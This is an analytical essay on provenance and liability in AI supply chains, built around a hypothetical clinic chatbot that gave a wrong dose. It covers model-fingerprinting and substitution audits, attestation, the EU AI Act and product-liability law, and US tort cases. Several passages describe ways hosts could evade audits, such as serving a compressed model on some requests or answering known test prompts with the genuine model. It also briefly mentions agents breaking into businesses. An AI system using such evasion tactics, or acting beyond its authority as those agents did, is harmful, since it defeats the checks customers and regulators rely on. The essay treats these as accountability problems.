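More recent figures are somewhat better. In *Auditing a Model-Hub Benchmark* (2026), a simple search of model cards found the correct base model for 54.3 per cent of 2,055 derived models, though the test included only models whose base was already known. Someone who knows the base model may still not know what the publisher did to it. *Towards Imputation of Pre-Trained Language Model Metadata using Semantic Fingerprinting* (2026) reports that more than half of Hugging Face's entries for the method of reuse, such as fine-tuning, compression or merging, are empty.

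### Composer 2 and Kimi

In March 2026 Cursor, which makes a popular coding tool, launched a model called Composer 2 without mentioning that it had started from Kimi K2.5, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. eWeek's *Cursor AI Admits Composer 2 Was Built on Moonshot’s Kimi Tech* (2026) credits the discovery to users who spotted references to Kimi, while The Decoder's *Cursor quietly built its new coding model* (2026) credits it to Kimi's staff. Cursor then confirmed the connection, and one of its employees said that about a quarter of the compute behind the final model had come from the base.

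Moonshot's statement, which Willison (2026) reproduces, congratulated Cursor and said that Cursor used Kimi through the hosting company Fireworks AI under "an authorized commercial partnership". Fireworks and Cursor knew that Composer 2 was built on Kimi, but Cursor's customers didn't. If Composer 2 had inherited a fault from Kimi, a business using Composer 2 would have had no reason to read reports of faults in Kimi.

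Cursor has since been more open. *Cursor Fits Its Model to Its Agent* describes the next version, Composer 2.5, as starting from Kimi's weights, but lists the additional training data as undisclosed, so customers know only part of where the model came from.

### Testing for a family resemblance

When the documents are missing or doubtful, an investigator can compare how two models behave. In *Model Provenance Testing for Large Language Models*, Nikolić, Baluta and Saxena (2025) prompt both models with the same random scraps of text and record the first token (a word or part of one) each produces. The similarity μ is the share of prompts on which the two tokens match.

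A high μ alone proves little, because unrelated models also agree on many words. The tester therefore also measures the suspect model's similarity, μᵢ, to each of several control models known not to be its ancestors. For each control i, the null hypothesis is that μ is no greater than μᵢ. The tester concludes that the suspect comes from the proposed parent only if they can reject this hypothesis for every control. They adjust the thresholds to keep the overall risk of a chance result at 5 per cent.

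Suppose B's model matches A's on 55 per cent of 1,000 prompts and matches the closest control on 40 per cent. The standard error of the difference is about 2.2 percentage points, so the gap is almost seven standard errors and chance can't plausibly explain it.

Nikolić and colleagues tested the method on two collections with more than 600 Hugging Face models in total. With 3,000 prompts per model, 90 to 95 per cent of the parents it identified were correct, and it found 80 to 90 per cent of the true relationships. Using more prompts made its identifications less reliable, because small differences became statistically significant. The difference between 43 and 40 per cent is within the noise at 1,000 prompts but more than four standard errors at 10,000, and a real difference that small may only mean that two developers used similar training text.

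Further training makes related models harder to recognise. The true parent was the most similar model in 93 per cent of cases in one collection and 89 per cent in the other. Nikolić and colleagues expect heavy fine-tuning on large, varied datasets to cause more missed matches. B's pharmacy dataset is small and narrow, so its model should be fairly easy to trace.

The test could also wrongly link the clinic's model to a medical model from an unrelated firm, because medicine constrains what both can say and may make their answers similar. The controls should therefore include other medical models. With only four randomly chosen controls, fewer than one in ten of the links the test reported in the more varied collection were correct. All the models had at most 4 billion weights, far fewer than most commercial models.

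An investigator with access to a model's weights can compare them directly with those of known base models. Bin Adil and Aamir's tool does this by sampling 100 to 300 megabytes of a model instead of reading the full 15 gigabytes. In a test, it identified the parent of all 13 derived models and raised no false alarms on 107 unrelated pairs, though a tool with a true false-alarm rate of almost 3 per cent could still produce that result. The tool can't detect distillation, in which a developer trains one model on another's answers, because no weights pass between the models.

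A fine-tuner that wanted to hide its base could probably defeat many of these tests. Nikolić and colleagues assume that nobody is trying to evade their test, and *Stemma* (2026), a newer method that needs only text from the suspect model, makes the same assumption. The tests are better suited to an omission like Cursor's than to a deliberate disguise. Even a correct result would show only that B's model came from A's, not that A's training caused the wrong dose.

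### Is the file the one B delivered?

Cryptography can answer this question almost perfectly. B computes a hash of the model file and signs it with a private key that only B holds:

s = Sign(private key, H(file)).

Anyone with B's public key can hash the file on C's machines and check it against s. If a single weight differs, the check fails. B should sign the adapter, the settings and the exact base weights together.

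The check can fail even when C has done nothing dishonest. If C compresses the weights, for example, the hash changes, so B would need to test and sign the compressed version too.

A valid signature from B shows only that someone with B's key signed the model. B can sign a bad model, or one whose origin it has misdescribed, and a thief who steals the key can sign anything. Last month's adapter also has a valid signature, so D couldn't tell from the signature alone that C had loaded an older version than the one D tested. To detect that, D would have to know which hash to expect.

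B could also sign a statement about how it made the model. Erfan and colleagues describe AIBoMGen, a system that produces a signed bill of materials during training, including hashes of the datasets. This is stronger evidence than a card that someone fills in afterwards. It could show that B trained on a particular file of conversations, but someone would still have to open the file to notice that hardly any of the conversations involved children.

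### Is the service running the model it names?

C could hold the right file but serve a different model. A smaller or more heavily compressed model costs less to run, and a customer can't recognise it from one answer. Asking the model what it is doesn't help much. In *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025) found that a system prompt telling other companies' models that they were Meta's Llama often made them misidentify themselves.

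Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, proposed a statistical check. The auditor collects several answers to each prompt from the service and from a trusted copy of the model, then counts how many positions in two answers have the same token. The distance between the two sources is

distance = (average match within the reference) + (average match within the service) − 2 × (average match between them).

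If two reference answers match at 20 positions on average, two service answers at 18, and a mixed pair at 12, the distance is 20 + 18 − (2 × 12) = 14. If the models were identical, all three averages would be the same and the distance would be about zero. To see whether 14 could be due to chance, the auditor repeatedly shuffles the answers between the two piles and recalculates the distance.

In summer 2024, 11 of 31 commercial services for Llama models gave answers that differed detectably from those of Meta's published weights. Each audit cost less than a dollar. But a difference isn't necessarily fraud, because compression, a watermark or a software error can also change the answers.

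Later researchers found that this kind of test can miss a substitution or wrongly report one. Cai and colleagues showed that a host could escape detection by sending only a fifth of requests to a compressed version of the model. A host could also recognise well-known test questions and answer only those with the genuine model. *CertClaim* (2026) observes that most audits compare a service with the claimed model in one configuration, so an innocent change of settings looks like a substitution. *AgentProv* (2026) records which of several equivalent tools a model chooses instead of comparing prose, and it detected the substitution in all 630 pairs of models tested. *CertClaim* argues that a new system prompt could change those choices too.

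*API-TAIL* (2026), from the company TokenRhythm Technologies, tries to allow for honest variation. The auditor runs the claimed model locally and calculates how surprising each of the service's answers would be if that model had written it:

z = (actual surprise − expected surprise) / standard deviation.

A different temperature or a default prompt tends to shift the scores of all the answers together, so the auditor first adjusts one temperature setting until the scores centre on zero. If a cheaper model handled some of the requests, individual answers still look strange after this adjustment. The auditor then counts the scores above 3 and raises an alarm if there are more than honest configurations normally produce.

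On 26 apparently honest services, the false-alarm rate never exceeded 6.9 per cent. With 200 requests, the method had at least a 69 per cent chance in 13 of 16 settings of detecting that a tenth of the answers came from another model. It did worst when the other model was the previous release of the same model, which it missed every time in one setting. D is worried about an older version, but C would have served it for every request, which should be easier to detect than a tenth of the answers. D couldn't run this test because it requires the tuned weights, but B could run it for a few cents.

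The worst published results come from resellers. *Real Money, Fake Models* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) examined "shadow APIs", which resell access to commercial models without disclosing how they get it. It tested 24 model offerings from three of these services, and 11 failed a fingerprint test, which compares answers to chosen questions with those of known models. One service's "GPT-5" looked more like a small open-weight model. These services aren't typical hosts, so 11 in 24 is not an estimate of the failure rate for firms like C.

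The results on medical questions are more worrying for the clinic. Gemini 2.5 Flash got 83.82 per cent right through Google's own API but only about 37 per cent through each of the three resellers. Yet the fingerprint test identified the model as Gemini 2.5 Flash at all three. Zhang and colleagues couldn't establish the cause. Even if the model's name was correct, customers could infer very little from it about the quality of the medical answers.

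An accusation based on one test may also be wrong. In a controlled trial, the fingerprint test wrongly flagged 3 per cent of honest services and missed 5 per cent of dishonest ones. At those rates, if 50 hosts in 1,000 were cheating, the test would flag about 48 of them and about 29 of the 950 honest hosts, so more than a third of the accusations would be false. And a test in September can't show what C was running in July.

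### Evidence from the hardware

Attestation can produce evidence at the time of the answer. Some server processors and recent Nvidia chips can run software in a protected area that the machine's operator can't normally read or alter. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026) explains that the hardware signs a measurement of the software it loaded at launch, and that a customer can trace the signature back to the chip maker.

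*Attestable Audit* (2026) describes a protected server running open-source software, which anyone can inspect, that hashes the model's weights as it loads them and adds the hash to the signed evidence. Without seeing the weights, D could compare that hash with the one B signed. If C stored the evidence with each answer, an investigator could check it months later.

The slowdown seems manageable. Cai and colleagues measured a drop in total output of less than 3 per cent when a protected server handled 64 requests at once, and about 15 per cent when it handled a single request. The bigger obstacles are that C has to offer the service and B has to publish its hashes.

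Attestation is weaker against a host determined to cheat. SecurityWeek reported that researchers had extracted attestation keys by placing a device between a server's processor and its memory, which also undermined Nvidia's protection. AMD replied in *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) that it planned no fix, because it doesn't design the feature to withstand physical attacks. The attack requires physical access to the machine, which the host under investigation usually has. Still, C is more likely to have loaded the wrong file by mistake than to have tampered with its own hardware, and attestation would expose that mistake.

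*FlashProve-Next* (Song, 2026) offers a mathematical proof that doesn't rely on the chip maker. The host publishes a commitment to its weights, settings and hidden prompts, then proves that a computation consistent with them produced the answer, without revealing any of them. With the default settings, the proof would still pass if the host had substituted just under half of the tokens. Stricter limits are possible but take more computation. One proof for a model with only 0.6 billion weights took about 450 seconds on a GPU, so the method isn't yet practical for a clinic's chatbot.

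### What suppliers must pass on in the EU

All of these methods work better if suppliers share hashes, version numbers and descriptions of their data. Since August 2, 2025, Article 53 of the AI Act has required providers of general-purpose models to give documentation to firms that build those models into their own systems. Providers get an extra two years for models that were already on the market by that date. Annex XII lists the minimum contents, which include the model's intended tasks, its size and licence, the software versions it needs, and the type and origin of its training data. The documentation must also give those firms a good understanding of the model's capabilities and limitations, but the provider can protect trade secrets.

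A may not owe D any of this. Article 53 exempts models under a free and open-source licence if their weights and basic technical information are public and they pose no systemic risk. Anyone can test an open model, which partly justifies the exemption, but public weights don't reveal the training data, and D has no contract with A. A must still publish a summary of its training content, which might mention medical websites but wouldn't identify an outdated dosing table.

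B probably owes nothing under Article 53 either. The European Commission's guidelines of July 2025 treat a fine-tuner as the provider of a new general-purpose model only if its training used more than a third of the compute that went into the original. (If the fine-tuner can't find out or estimate the original figure, the threshold is a third of 10²³ operations for ordinary models and a third of 10²⁵ for those with systemic risk.)

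By a common rule of thumb, training takes about six operations per weight per token. If A trained 8 billion weights on 15 trillion tokens, it used about 7 × 10²³ operations. If B then trained the same weights three times on 50,000 conversations of 1,000 tokens each, it used about 7 × 10¹⁸, or one hundred-thousandth as much.

The threshold saves thousands of small firms from documenting a general-purpose model, and a firm that exceeds it has to document only its own changes. But the threshold is a poor measure of danger, because 100 ordinary examples were enough to make Llama answer most harmful requests in Guo and colleagues' experiments.

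If three quarters of Composer 2's compute was Cursor's own, Cursor used three times the compute that went into Kimi, which would put it at nine times the threshold. In its template for the public summary, the Commission asks providers to name any general-purpose model they modified, so a European customer should now be able to find out about a base like Kimi.

Article 25 could help the clinic more. It requires the provider of a high-risk system to have a written agreement with the suppliers of its components and services, specifying the information and technical access the provider needs to comply with the Act. If D's assistant is high-risk and D is its provider, D would need such agreements with B and C. Like the other high-risk duties, this one doesn't apply yet, and it also protects trade secrets. The agreement must cover what D needs to comply, which may be less than an investigator would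 want after an injury.

| Fact needed to explain the wrong dose | Who has it | Would an EU duty bring it to D? |
|---|---|---|
| Intended uses and known limits of the base model | A | Yes under Article 53, unless A's model is exempt |
| General kinds of pretraining data | A | Yes, in the public summary |
| The outdated dosing table | A | No |
| Which base model B used | B | Possibly, through an Article 25 agreement |
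| The shortage of children in B's conversations | B | Possibly, through an Article 25 agreement |
| The version and settings in use that day | C | Possibly, through an Article 25 agreement |
| How B's training and D's prompt interact | Nobody until someone tests it | No |

D could ask B now, without waiting for Article 25, for the name of the base model, a breakdown of patients' ages in the training data and a signed hash of each version. It could also ask C to return the hash of the loaded model with every answer. None of this would expose A's pretraining text or B's patients. A small clinic may not have the bargaining power to insist on it, but B and C could offer it to all their customers at little cost. It would also help B show that it had delivered the right model, and C show that it had run it.

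## Who pays under present law when the cause is hidden?

A patient who sues over the wrong dose normally has to prove that they suffered a kind of damage the law compensates, that the defendant was careless or its product defective, and that the carelessness or defect caused the damage. Hospital records may be enough to prove the damage. The other two points depend on what A, B, C and D did, and the firms hold nearly all the evidence about that.

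Each firm can also admit that the dose was wrong but deny that its own work caused the error. If the patient has to prove the case against each firm separately and fails each time, nobody pays, even though all four agree that the assistant caused the injury.

The law can avoid that result in several ways. Under strict liability, a firm must pay for harm whether or not it was careless. A presumption lets a court treat something as proved unless the defendant disproves it. Joint and several liability lets the injured person collect the whole sum from any one of the liable firms. The European Union is about to apply all three to software, while American courts apply some of them, depending on the state.

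### What the new EU rules cover

The European Parliament and Council's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), known as the Product Liability Directive, replaces rules from 1985. It makes manufacturers strictly liable for injuries from defective products that reach the market or enter service after December 8, 2026. Any injured individual can claim compensation, including a child whose parent followed the assistant's advice.

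If D launched its assistant in October 2026, the old rules still apply to it. Januschewsky (2026), in *Neue Produkthaftung*, notes that lawyers used to dispute whether software was a product under those rules. A later update could bring the assistant under the new directive, because a substantially changed product counts as new from the date of the change.

The directive settles the old dispute by defining software as a product, whether it runs on the customer's device or in the cloud. Its preamble names AI systems. But the preamble also excludes information, such as the content of an e-book, and D could argue that a wrong dose is only information. The EU's Court of Justice accepted a similar argument in the 2021 *Krone* case, about a newspaper column that told readers to leave grated horseradish on the skin for hours instead of minutes. The court held that the mistake didn't make the newspaper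 a defective product. The comparison seems weak, because a newspaper prints a fixed text and the assistant's software computes a new answer for each patient, but the courts haven't yet decided how to distinguish software from information.

Under the EU's Product Liability Directive, a product is defective if it lacks the safety that the public is entitled to expect or that the law requires. Courts must consider foreseeable use, the needs of the intended users and the foreseeable effects of other products used with it. A notice under the chat window that the assistant can make mistakes wouldn't be enough, since the directive's preamble states that warnings can't make an otherwise defective product safe.

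The directive compensates for death, physical injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damage to property that isn't used exclusively for work, and the loss of data that isn't used for work. It abolishes the old 500-euro deduction from property claims. It covers financial loss only when the loss results from one of these kinds of damage, and it doesn't cover discrimination or a breach of privacy alone. A student wrongly accused by exam-monitoring software would therefore have to rely on other laws. ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) reports that on October 13, JPMorgan Chase warned customers that they would bear any losses if they gave an AI agent their login details. The directive wouldn't change that.

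### How each firm could be liable

| Firm | Why it might have to pay | Its best defence |
|---|---|---|
| A, base developer | Its model is a defective component | It supplied free and open-source software outside any commercial activity |
| B, fine-tuner | Its tuned model is a defective component, or it substantially modified A's model | The design of D's assistant caused the defect |
| C, host | It provided a defective service that the assistant needs in order to work | It correctly ran the version that D ordered |
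| D, deployer | It developed the assistant and put its name on it | The assistant was as safe as the public could expect |

D is the easiest party to hold liable. A manufacturer is anyone who develops a product or presents it as their own, and is also liable for defective components they chose to build in. The patient therefore only has to prove that the assistant as a whole was defective and caused the injury, not whether the fault came from A's text, B's conversations or D's prompt. Offering the assistant free of charge doesn't exempt D, and public funding wouldn't either.

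To hold B liable, the patient must show that B's model was defective and made the assistant defective. B is not liable if it proves that the defect was due to the assistant's design or D's instructions. In the invented figures for the substitution test, B's model gave a wrong dose 3 per cent of the time with a neutral prompt and 20 per cent with D's prompt. B would blame D's request for short answers. The patient could reply that B should have expected this request because many deployers make it, and that a 3 per cent error rate is already too high for a model trained to discuss medicines.

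B could also count as the manufacturer of A's model if B modified it substantially. Where product-safety law sets no threshold, a modification is substantial if it changes the product's performance, purpose or type in a way the original manufacturer didn't foresee in its risk assessment, and also increases or alters the danger. Turning a general model into a pharmacy assistant might meet both conditions, unless A had foreseen medical fine-tuning. A modifier isn't liable for defects in parts the modification didn't affect. Someone who replaces a car's brakes can use this defence if sued over the engine, but B would find it much harder to use because fine-tuning can change a model's answers on any subject.

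C's position is less certain. The directive treats a digital service as a component if the product couldn't perform one of its functions without the service and the manufacturer agreed to its use. The assistant can't answer without C's computers, which suggests that C is covered. But the preamble excludes internet access, and a host that only rents out machines might argue that its service is similar. That argument would be weak if C chose the version and loaded the wrong one.

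A may be exempt, because the directive doesn't cover free and open-source software developed or supplied outside a commercial activity. Charging for the software counts as commercial activity, and so does collecting personal data in return, unless the data is used only to improve security or compatibility. Putting the software in a public repository isn't enough by itself. A company that publishes weights to attract customers to its paid services is a harder case. Januschewsky, who builds his own software tools, thinks a free download on a company's website probably falls outside the exemption, though he says he is unsure. A's licence matters too, because the preamble describes open-source software as free for anyone to use, change and redistribute, and some open-weight licences restrict use.

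If A is exempt, the patient can still be compensated, because the manufacturer that built the free component into a commercial product is liable for that component's defects. B or D would therefore pay for harm caused by an outdated dosing table in A's data.

Any of the four could try to prove that scientific and technical knowledge wasn't advanced enough for anyone to discover the defect. The standard is the most advanced knowledge accessible to anyone, not what the firm knew. B and D would struggle to prove this for a fault that a few dozen questions to the combined system would have revealed. A would have a better chance with a strange side effect of pretraining that researchers described only later.

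### Getting the evidence, or doing without it

A patient who presents a plausible claim can ask the court to order the defendant to disclose relevant evidence. The court can require the defendant to compile new documents and present them in an understandable form. It must limit the order to what is necessary and proportionate, and it can protect trade secrets, for example by restricting who may attend a hearing.

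The order covers only evidence that the defendant has. If the patient sues D alone, D must produce its own prompt and logs, but the patient may not be able to get C's record of the joined text. The directive leaves disclosure by third parties, and disclosure before a lawsuit, to national law. The patient could sue C as well, but would need a plausible claim against C and might have to pay C's legal costs if the claim failed.

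The directive then provides several presumptions:

| What the patient shows | What the court presumes |
|---|---|
| The defendant failed to disclose relevant evidence as ordered | The product was defective |
| The product broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent this kind of damage | The product was defective |
| An obvious malfunction caused the damage in ordinary use | The product was defective |
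| The product was defective, and such defects typically cause this damage | The defect caused the damage |
| Proof is excessively difficult despite disclosure, and a defect or causal link is likely | The defect, the causal link or both |

The last presumption suits AI best. The preamble mentions machine learning as a source of complexity, and a claimant doesn't have to explain how the AI system works or why that makes proof hard. National courts often demand a high degree of probability, but under this presumption the patient needs to show only that a defect or a causal link is likely. In the invented test, at least 90 per cent of wrong doses would not have happened without B's fine-tuning. A strict judge might not accept that as proof that this patient's dose depended on the fine-tuning, but it should comfortably show that this was likely.

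Firms can rebut every presumption. D could produce a log showing that the assistant gave the correct dose and the parent misread it. A firm with good records therefore has an advantage over one that kept none.

If C erased the conversation after 30 days under its normal policy, it no longer has that evidence to disclose, so the presumption for failing to disclose may not apply. The patient would then have to rely on the presumption for cases where proof is excessively difficult. The European Parliament and Council give an example that would help the patient, in which a court presumes a product defective because it lacks legally required logging. But the AI Act's logging duties don't apply until December 2027 at the earliest, so until then the patient would need to find a logging duty in another law.

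### One firm pays, then the firms argue

Suppose the court values the injury at €500,000 and holds both B and D liable. The patient can collect the full amount from D, and D can then try to recover part of it from B. National law determines their shares. The two firms may need thousands of test runs to settle who contributed more, but the patient doesn't have to wait for the result.

Another person's mistake doesn't reduce what a liable firm owes the patient. If a parent also misjudged the dose, or an outside pharmacist failed to catch the error, D would still owe the full amount for the damage its product helped cause. The patient's own carelessness can reduce the award, but a fourteen-year-old who trusted a clinic's assistant probably wasn't careless, since manufacturers must allow for the foreseeable behaviour of children.

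The law lets D agree by contract not to recover anything from B if B was a small software enterprise when it put its model on the market. Under such an agreement, the patient can still sue B, but if the patient collects from D, D bears the whole cost, even if B's data was the main problem.

Claimants generally have three years to sue from the date they knew, or should have known, about the damage, the defect and the identity of a liable firm. That last condition helps in a long chain, where the patient may not hear of B until D names it in its defence. The right to compensation normally expires ten years after the product reached the market, or 25 years if the injury was slow to appear.

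### Some countries will be late

The directive takes effect through national laws, which were due by December 9, 2026. Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026), written less than four months before the deadline, found that Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania had finished theirs. Twelve countries had drafts, seven had taken first steps, and five (Greece, Luxembourg, Malta, Portugal and Spain) had made no known public progress.

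Germany has since joined the first group. Its parliament passed the law on October 8, and according to *Neues Produkthaftungsrecht* (Nicolas, 2026), it covers apps, cloud services and AI systems from December 9. In Austria, consultation on a ministry draft ended on November 12, and Januschewsky found that no government bill was before parliament on December 4.

A delay could matter a great deal to an injured person, who generally can't enforce a directive directly against a private company. A patient in a country that missed the deadline would have to rely on the old national law, which judges must interpret in line with the directive as far as the law's wording allows. The patient might also sue the state for failing to act, but that is a slow way to recover medical costs.

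National versions also differ, although the directive is meant to prevent stricter or looser rules on most points. Finland will exclude the defence that nobody could have discovered the defect, as the directive permits. Reed Smith also reports that the Finnish and Swedish proposals use less demanding language for the presumption about excessive difficulty. The directive doesn't expressly allow that, so courts may have to decide whether it is valid.

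### The AI Liability Directive

The European Commission proposed a second law in 2022, the AI Liability Directive, for claims based on carelessness. In some cases it would have let courts presume that a firm's carelessness had caused an AI system's output. It would also have let them order the providers and users of high-risk systems to disclose evidence, including firms that weren't defendants, once the claimant had made reasonable attempts to get it from the defendant. If D's assistant counted as high-risk, the patient might have obtained B's records without suing B.

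The Commission withdrew the proposal in 2025 as part of its effort to simplify EU law. On October 22, 2026, the parties that support Commission President Ursula von der Leyen disagreed in the European Parliament about whether to bring it back. In *Von der Leyen’s centrist allies clash over AI liability rules*, Stanciuc (2026) reports that Maltese Socialist Alex Agius Saliba called the withdrawal "a big mistake". Dutch Green Kim van Sparrentak compared AI to an exploding phone charger, for which the law holds the manufacturer liable. She wants a liability act that also covers the development and testing of AI.

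Arba Kokalari, a Swedish member from the centre-right, replied that the EU already has a full rulebook in the AI Act, parts of which don't apply yet, and accused the other side of "screaming for more regulation". According to Jahangir, Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's technology chief, has also said the Act is enough for autonomous agents. The disagreement doesn't follow party lines exactly. Risto Uuk told Jahangir that Axel Voss, a German centre-right member, was among those pointing to gaps in the law.

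Neither side's main argument quite fits the dispute. The AI Act can't replace a liability law, because it imposes duties and fines but gives an injured person no right to compensation. The phone charger is a poor example for the other side, because the Product Liability Directive will already treat defective AI that injures someone much like a defective charger.

The stronger argument for a new law is that the directive leaves out some kinds of harm. A rejected job applicant can't use it to claim for discrimination, and a company can't use it at all. If an agent in a developer's internal test broke into a European business, as agents did elsewhere in 2026, the business would have to rely on national law and prove carelessness, even though most of the evidence would be in the developer's logs. Covering testing, as Van Sparrentak demands, would address this gap. Reviving the old proposal might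 not, because its disclosure rule applied only to high-risk systems.

### How American law treats a hidden cause

The United States has no federal law equivalent to the directive. Injured people mostly sue under state law, for negligence or for a defective product. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and former White House AI adviser David Sacks argue that existing liability law would work better than new rules. Eastland reports that few precedents address who pays for the actions of AI agents. Ben Hayum of the Center for a New American Security, a think tank, said it is unsettled whether AI companies must secure their models against contributing to harm, or whether users share the responsibility.

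American patients have a considerable advantage over European ones because they can usually demand documents from firms they haven't sued. Once a case against D is under way, the patient can subpoena C's logs. But the case has to reach that stage, and the search can be expensive. If C routinely deleted the logs before it had reason to expect a lawsuit, a court normally wouldn't penalise it.

Courts seldom presume a defect just because a product is complex, but they have sometimes shifted the burden of proof when the cause was hidden. In *Ybarra v. Spangard* (1944), a patient woke from an appendix operation with an injured shoulder and couldn't say who had caused it. California's Supreme Court allowed an inference of negligence against the doctors and nurses involved, which put pressure on them to explain. In *Summers v. Tice* (1948), two hunters carelessly fired towards a third, and nobody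 could tell whose shot had hit his eye. The same court made each hunter prove that his shot hadn't caused the injury.

Neither precedent fits the clinic's case neatly. Both hunters had been careless, but the clinic's patient would first have to prove that B and D were too. The medical staff in *Ybarra* had the patient in their care, while A and B never dealt with the clinic's patient. A court could extend either rule to AI supply chains, but the patient's lawyer couldn't count on it.

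### The claim against Google in *Garcia*

The closest American case to the clinic's chain is *Garcia v. Character Technologies*. In 2024, Megan Garcia sued the company behind the Character.AI app, its founders and Google in federal court in Florida. Her fourteen-year-old son, Sewell Setzer, had killed himself after months of conversations with the app's chatbots. The founders had worked on language models at Google before starting the company, and Google later rehired them and licensed the company's technology. Google said it had not created or managed the app.

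One of her claims treated Google as the maker of a component. Under the usual American rule, a component maker is liable if the component was itself defective and caused the harm, or if the maker substantially participated in integrating a sound component into a product and the integration made the product defective. A company that merely sells a general-purpose part, such as a standard screw, normally isn't responsible for what the buyer makes with it.

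In May 2025, Judge Anne Conway allowed most of the case to continue, including the component claim. She found that Garcia had adequately alleged that Google took a substantial part in integrating its models into the app. She treated the app as a product for claims about its design, but not for claims about the ideas its characters expressed. She also declined at that stage to rule that the chatbot's output was protected speech.

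The ruling assumed Garcia's allegations were true and decided only whether the case could proceed. The parties agreed to settle in January 2026 on undisclosed terms, before a jury could consider what Google had contributed. The case shows that a claim against an upstream firm can survive an early challenge, but the ruling doesn't bind other courts.

The component claim would also matter if the app's maker ran out of money. In an American bankruptcy, lawsuits against the bankrupt company normally stop, and people with unpaid claims, including unpaid settlements, share what is left with its other creditors. They may also recover something from the company's insurance. A lawsuit against a solvent component maker can usually continue, so an injured family could receive full compensation if Google was legally responsible, and only a small fraction of it if not.

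In the clinic's case, A looks most like the seller of a standard part, because it published its weights and had no role in the assistant. B is more exposed to liability, especially if its staff helped D connect the model or write the prompt.

### California's AB 316

California's AB 316, which took effect on January 1, 2026, prevents a defendant that developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing that the AI caused the harm autonomously. A, B and D therefore couldn't tell a jury that the model had acted on its own and that no human organisation should answer for the harm.

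AB 316 stops firms from blaming the AI but leaves their other defences available. A firm can still dispute that it caused the harm, argue that the harm was unforeseeable or argue that someone else was at fault. The patient's main difficulty therefore remains, because the firms can still blame one another.

In a California case, a court would probably treat D as providing a medical service, not selling a product, so the patient would have to show that D was careless. D's failure to test the prompt on any question about a child would be good evidence of carelessness. If the court accepted that a model is a product, the patient could bring a product claim against B. One way to prove a defective design is to point to a safer alternative, such as training data with enough conversations about children.

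How much the patient receives may then depend on how a jury divides the blame. In California negligence cases, each responsible firm can owe all of the economic losses, such as medical bills, but only its own share of compensation for pain and suffering. Suppose the bills are $300,000, the pain and suffering is worth $200,000, and the jury finds D 40 per cent responsible and B 60 per cent. D owes up to $300,000 for the bills and $80,000 for pain and suffering. If B has no money, the patient loses B's $120,000 share for pain and suffering. Under the European directive, a patient could collect the full amount from D, as long as national law compensates for pain and suffering.

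### Suits by states and a bill in Congress

State governments can sue without waiting for an injured person to do so. Tech Policy Press's *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (2026) reports that eight state attorneys general sued OpenAI on October 14, after Florida did so in June. They allege that OpenAI presented ChatGPT as safe, especially for children, when it wasn't. OpenAI replied that it has "industry-leading age-specific protections".

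OpenAI trains, runs and sells ChatGPT, so it can't blame another firm in the chain for the model. A claim that a company misled the public about safety also doesn't require anyone to identify which training stage was at fault. A state could make a similar claim against D if D had advertised its assistant as safe for teenagers without checking. But in such suits states usually seek penalties and changes in conduct, and any money may go to the state instead of the patient.

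Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Chris Murphy, a Democrat, have proposed making both developers and operators of AI agents liable for hacking. Under the division Hawley announced on September 29, AI firms would be liable for reckless design and users for reckless deployment (Roll Call, *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents*, 2026). The two senators had introduced the bill by October 1, and it provides for criminal as well as civil liability (Graham, *AI firms should be held liable for their models’ actions, lawmakers say*, 2026). It isn't law, and Hawley's support for new regulation puts him at odds with the White House and much of his party.

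The bill wouldn't help the clinic's patient, because it concerns hacking. Where it does apply, it divides liability between design and deployment, so a hospital whose systems an agent had disabled would still need to know whether the developer had built the agent recklessly or the operator had given it reckless instructions. An agent's behaviour often depends on both its design and its instructions. Recklessness is also harder to prove than carelessness, since it generally means ignoring a serious risk that the firm knew about or that was obvious. A developer that can't see how its customers use a model could say it knew of no such risk.

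### How contracts move the cost

The firm that pays the patient may not bear the final cost. An indemnity is a promise to cover another party's losses from certain claims. A liability cap limits what one party can recover from the other, often to the fees paid over some period.

Suppose D pays B €2,000 a month under a contract that limits B's liability to one year's fees. If D pays the patient €500,000 and the cap is valid, D can recover at most €24,000 from B, about 5 per cent, even if the evidence clearly points to B's training data. C's standard terms might also require D to indemnify C against claims from D's users. If the patient then sued C and won, C could recover the money from D. D is the smallest firm in the chain and has the least technical evidence, but it could end up paying almost everything. B has no such agreement with A, whose licence probably offers the weights "as is",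 without any warranty.

These contracts don't bind the patient, because a contract can't normally take rights away from someone who never agreed to it. A child whose parent used the assistant has accepted nothing from A, B, C or D. The patient may, however, have clicked to accept D's terms of use. In the EU, accepting them doesn't affect a claim under the directive, which invalidates any term that limits a manufacturer's liability to the injured person. In the United States, the effect varies by state, but minors can often cancel contracts they have made, and California's Supreme Court refused to enforce a hospital's liability waiver in *Tunkl v. Regents* (1963).

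An indemnity also protects C only up to the amount D can pay. If D has promised to cover C's losses but has no insurance and few assets, C will have to pay the patient itself. C therefore has a reason to ask about D's insurance before signing, and perhaps to care how D tests its assistant.

Contracts can require firms to share evidence as well as money. Reed Smith advises companies to check that their supply agreements give them access to the information they would need to defend a product liability claim. A right to C's logs and B's test results might be worth more to D than a slightly higher cap. Without them, D may be unable to rebut a presumption in court or prove afterwards that B should share the cost.

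## Should liability follow the ability to see?

Present law often lets a patient collect from one firm and leaves the firms to argue over which of them should bear the cost. One proposal is to hold liable whoever was able to see the failure.

The economic case for this comes from *The Costs of Accidents* (1970), in which the legal scholar Guido Calabresi proposed charging the cheapest cost avoider, the party that could have prevented the accident at the lowest cost. That party then has a reason to take every precaution that costs less than the harm it prevents. A firm that can see failures is often the cheapest cost avoider, because it can fix what it notices. In the invented test results, D could see from about 100 runs that its prompt had raised the error rate and might lower it by changing one sentence, while A might have to search billions of documents.

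Another argument is that when a court can't find out what happened, one side still has to lose, and a firm with logs can show what happened much more easily than a patient can. The Future of Life Institute (2026) writes in its summary of a model bill on AI liability, "Victims can't prove what they can't see." Sharkey (2024), in *Products Liability for Artificial Intelligence*, also treats the secrecy of manufacturers' processes as a reason to hold them strictly liable.

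Calabresi's test is hard to apply to the clinic's chain because the cheapest cost avoider depends on the fault. C can most cheaply prevent an outdated version from running, B can most cheaply add conversations about children, and only A can correct its pretraining text. Because nobody knows which fault caused the failure, a court could not identify the cheapest cost avoider.

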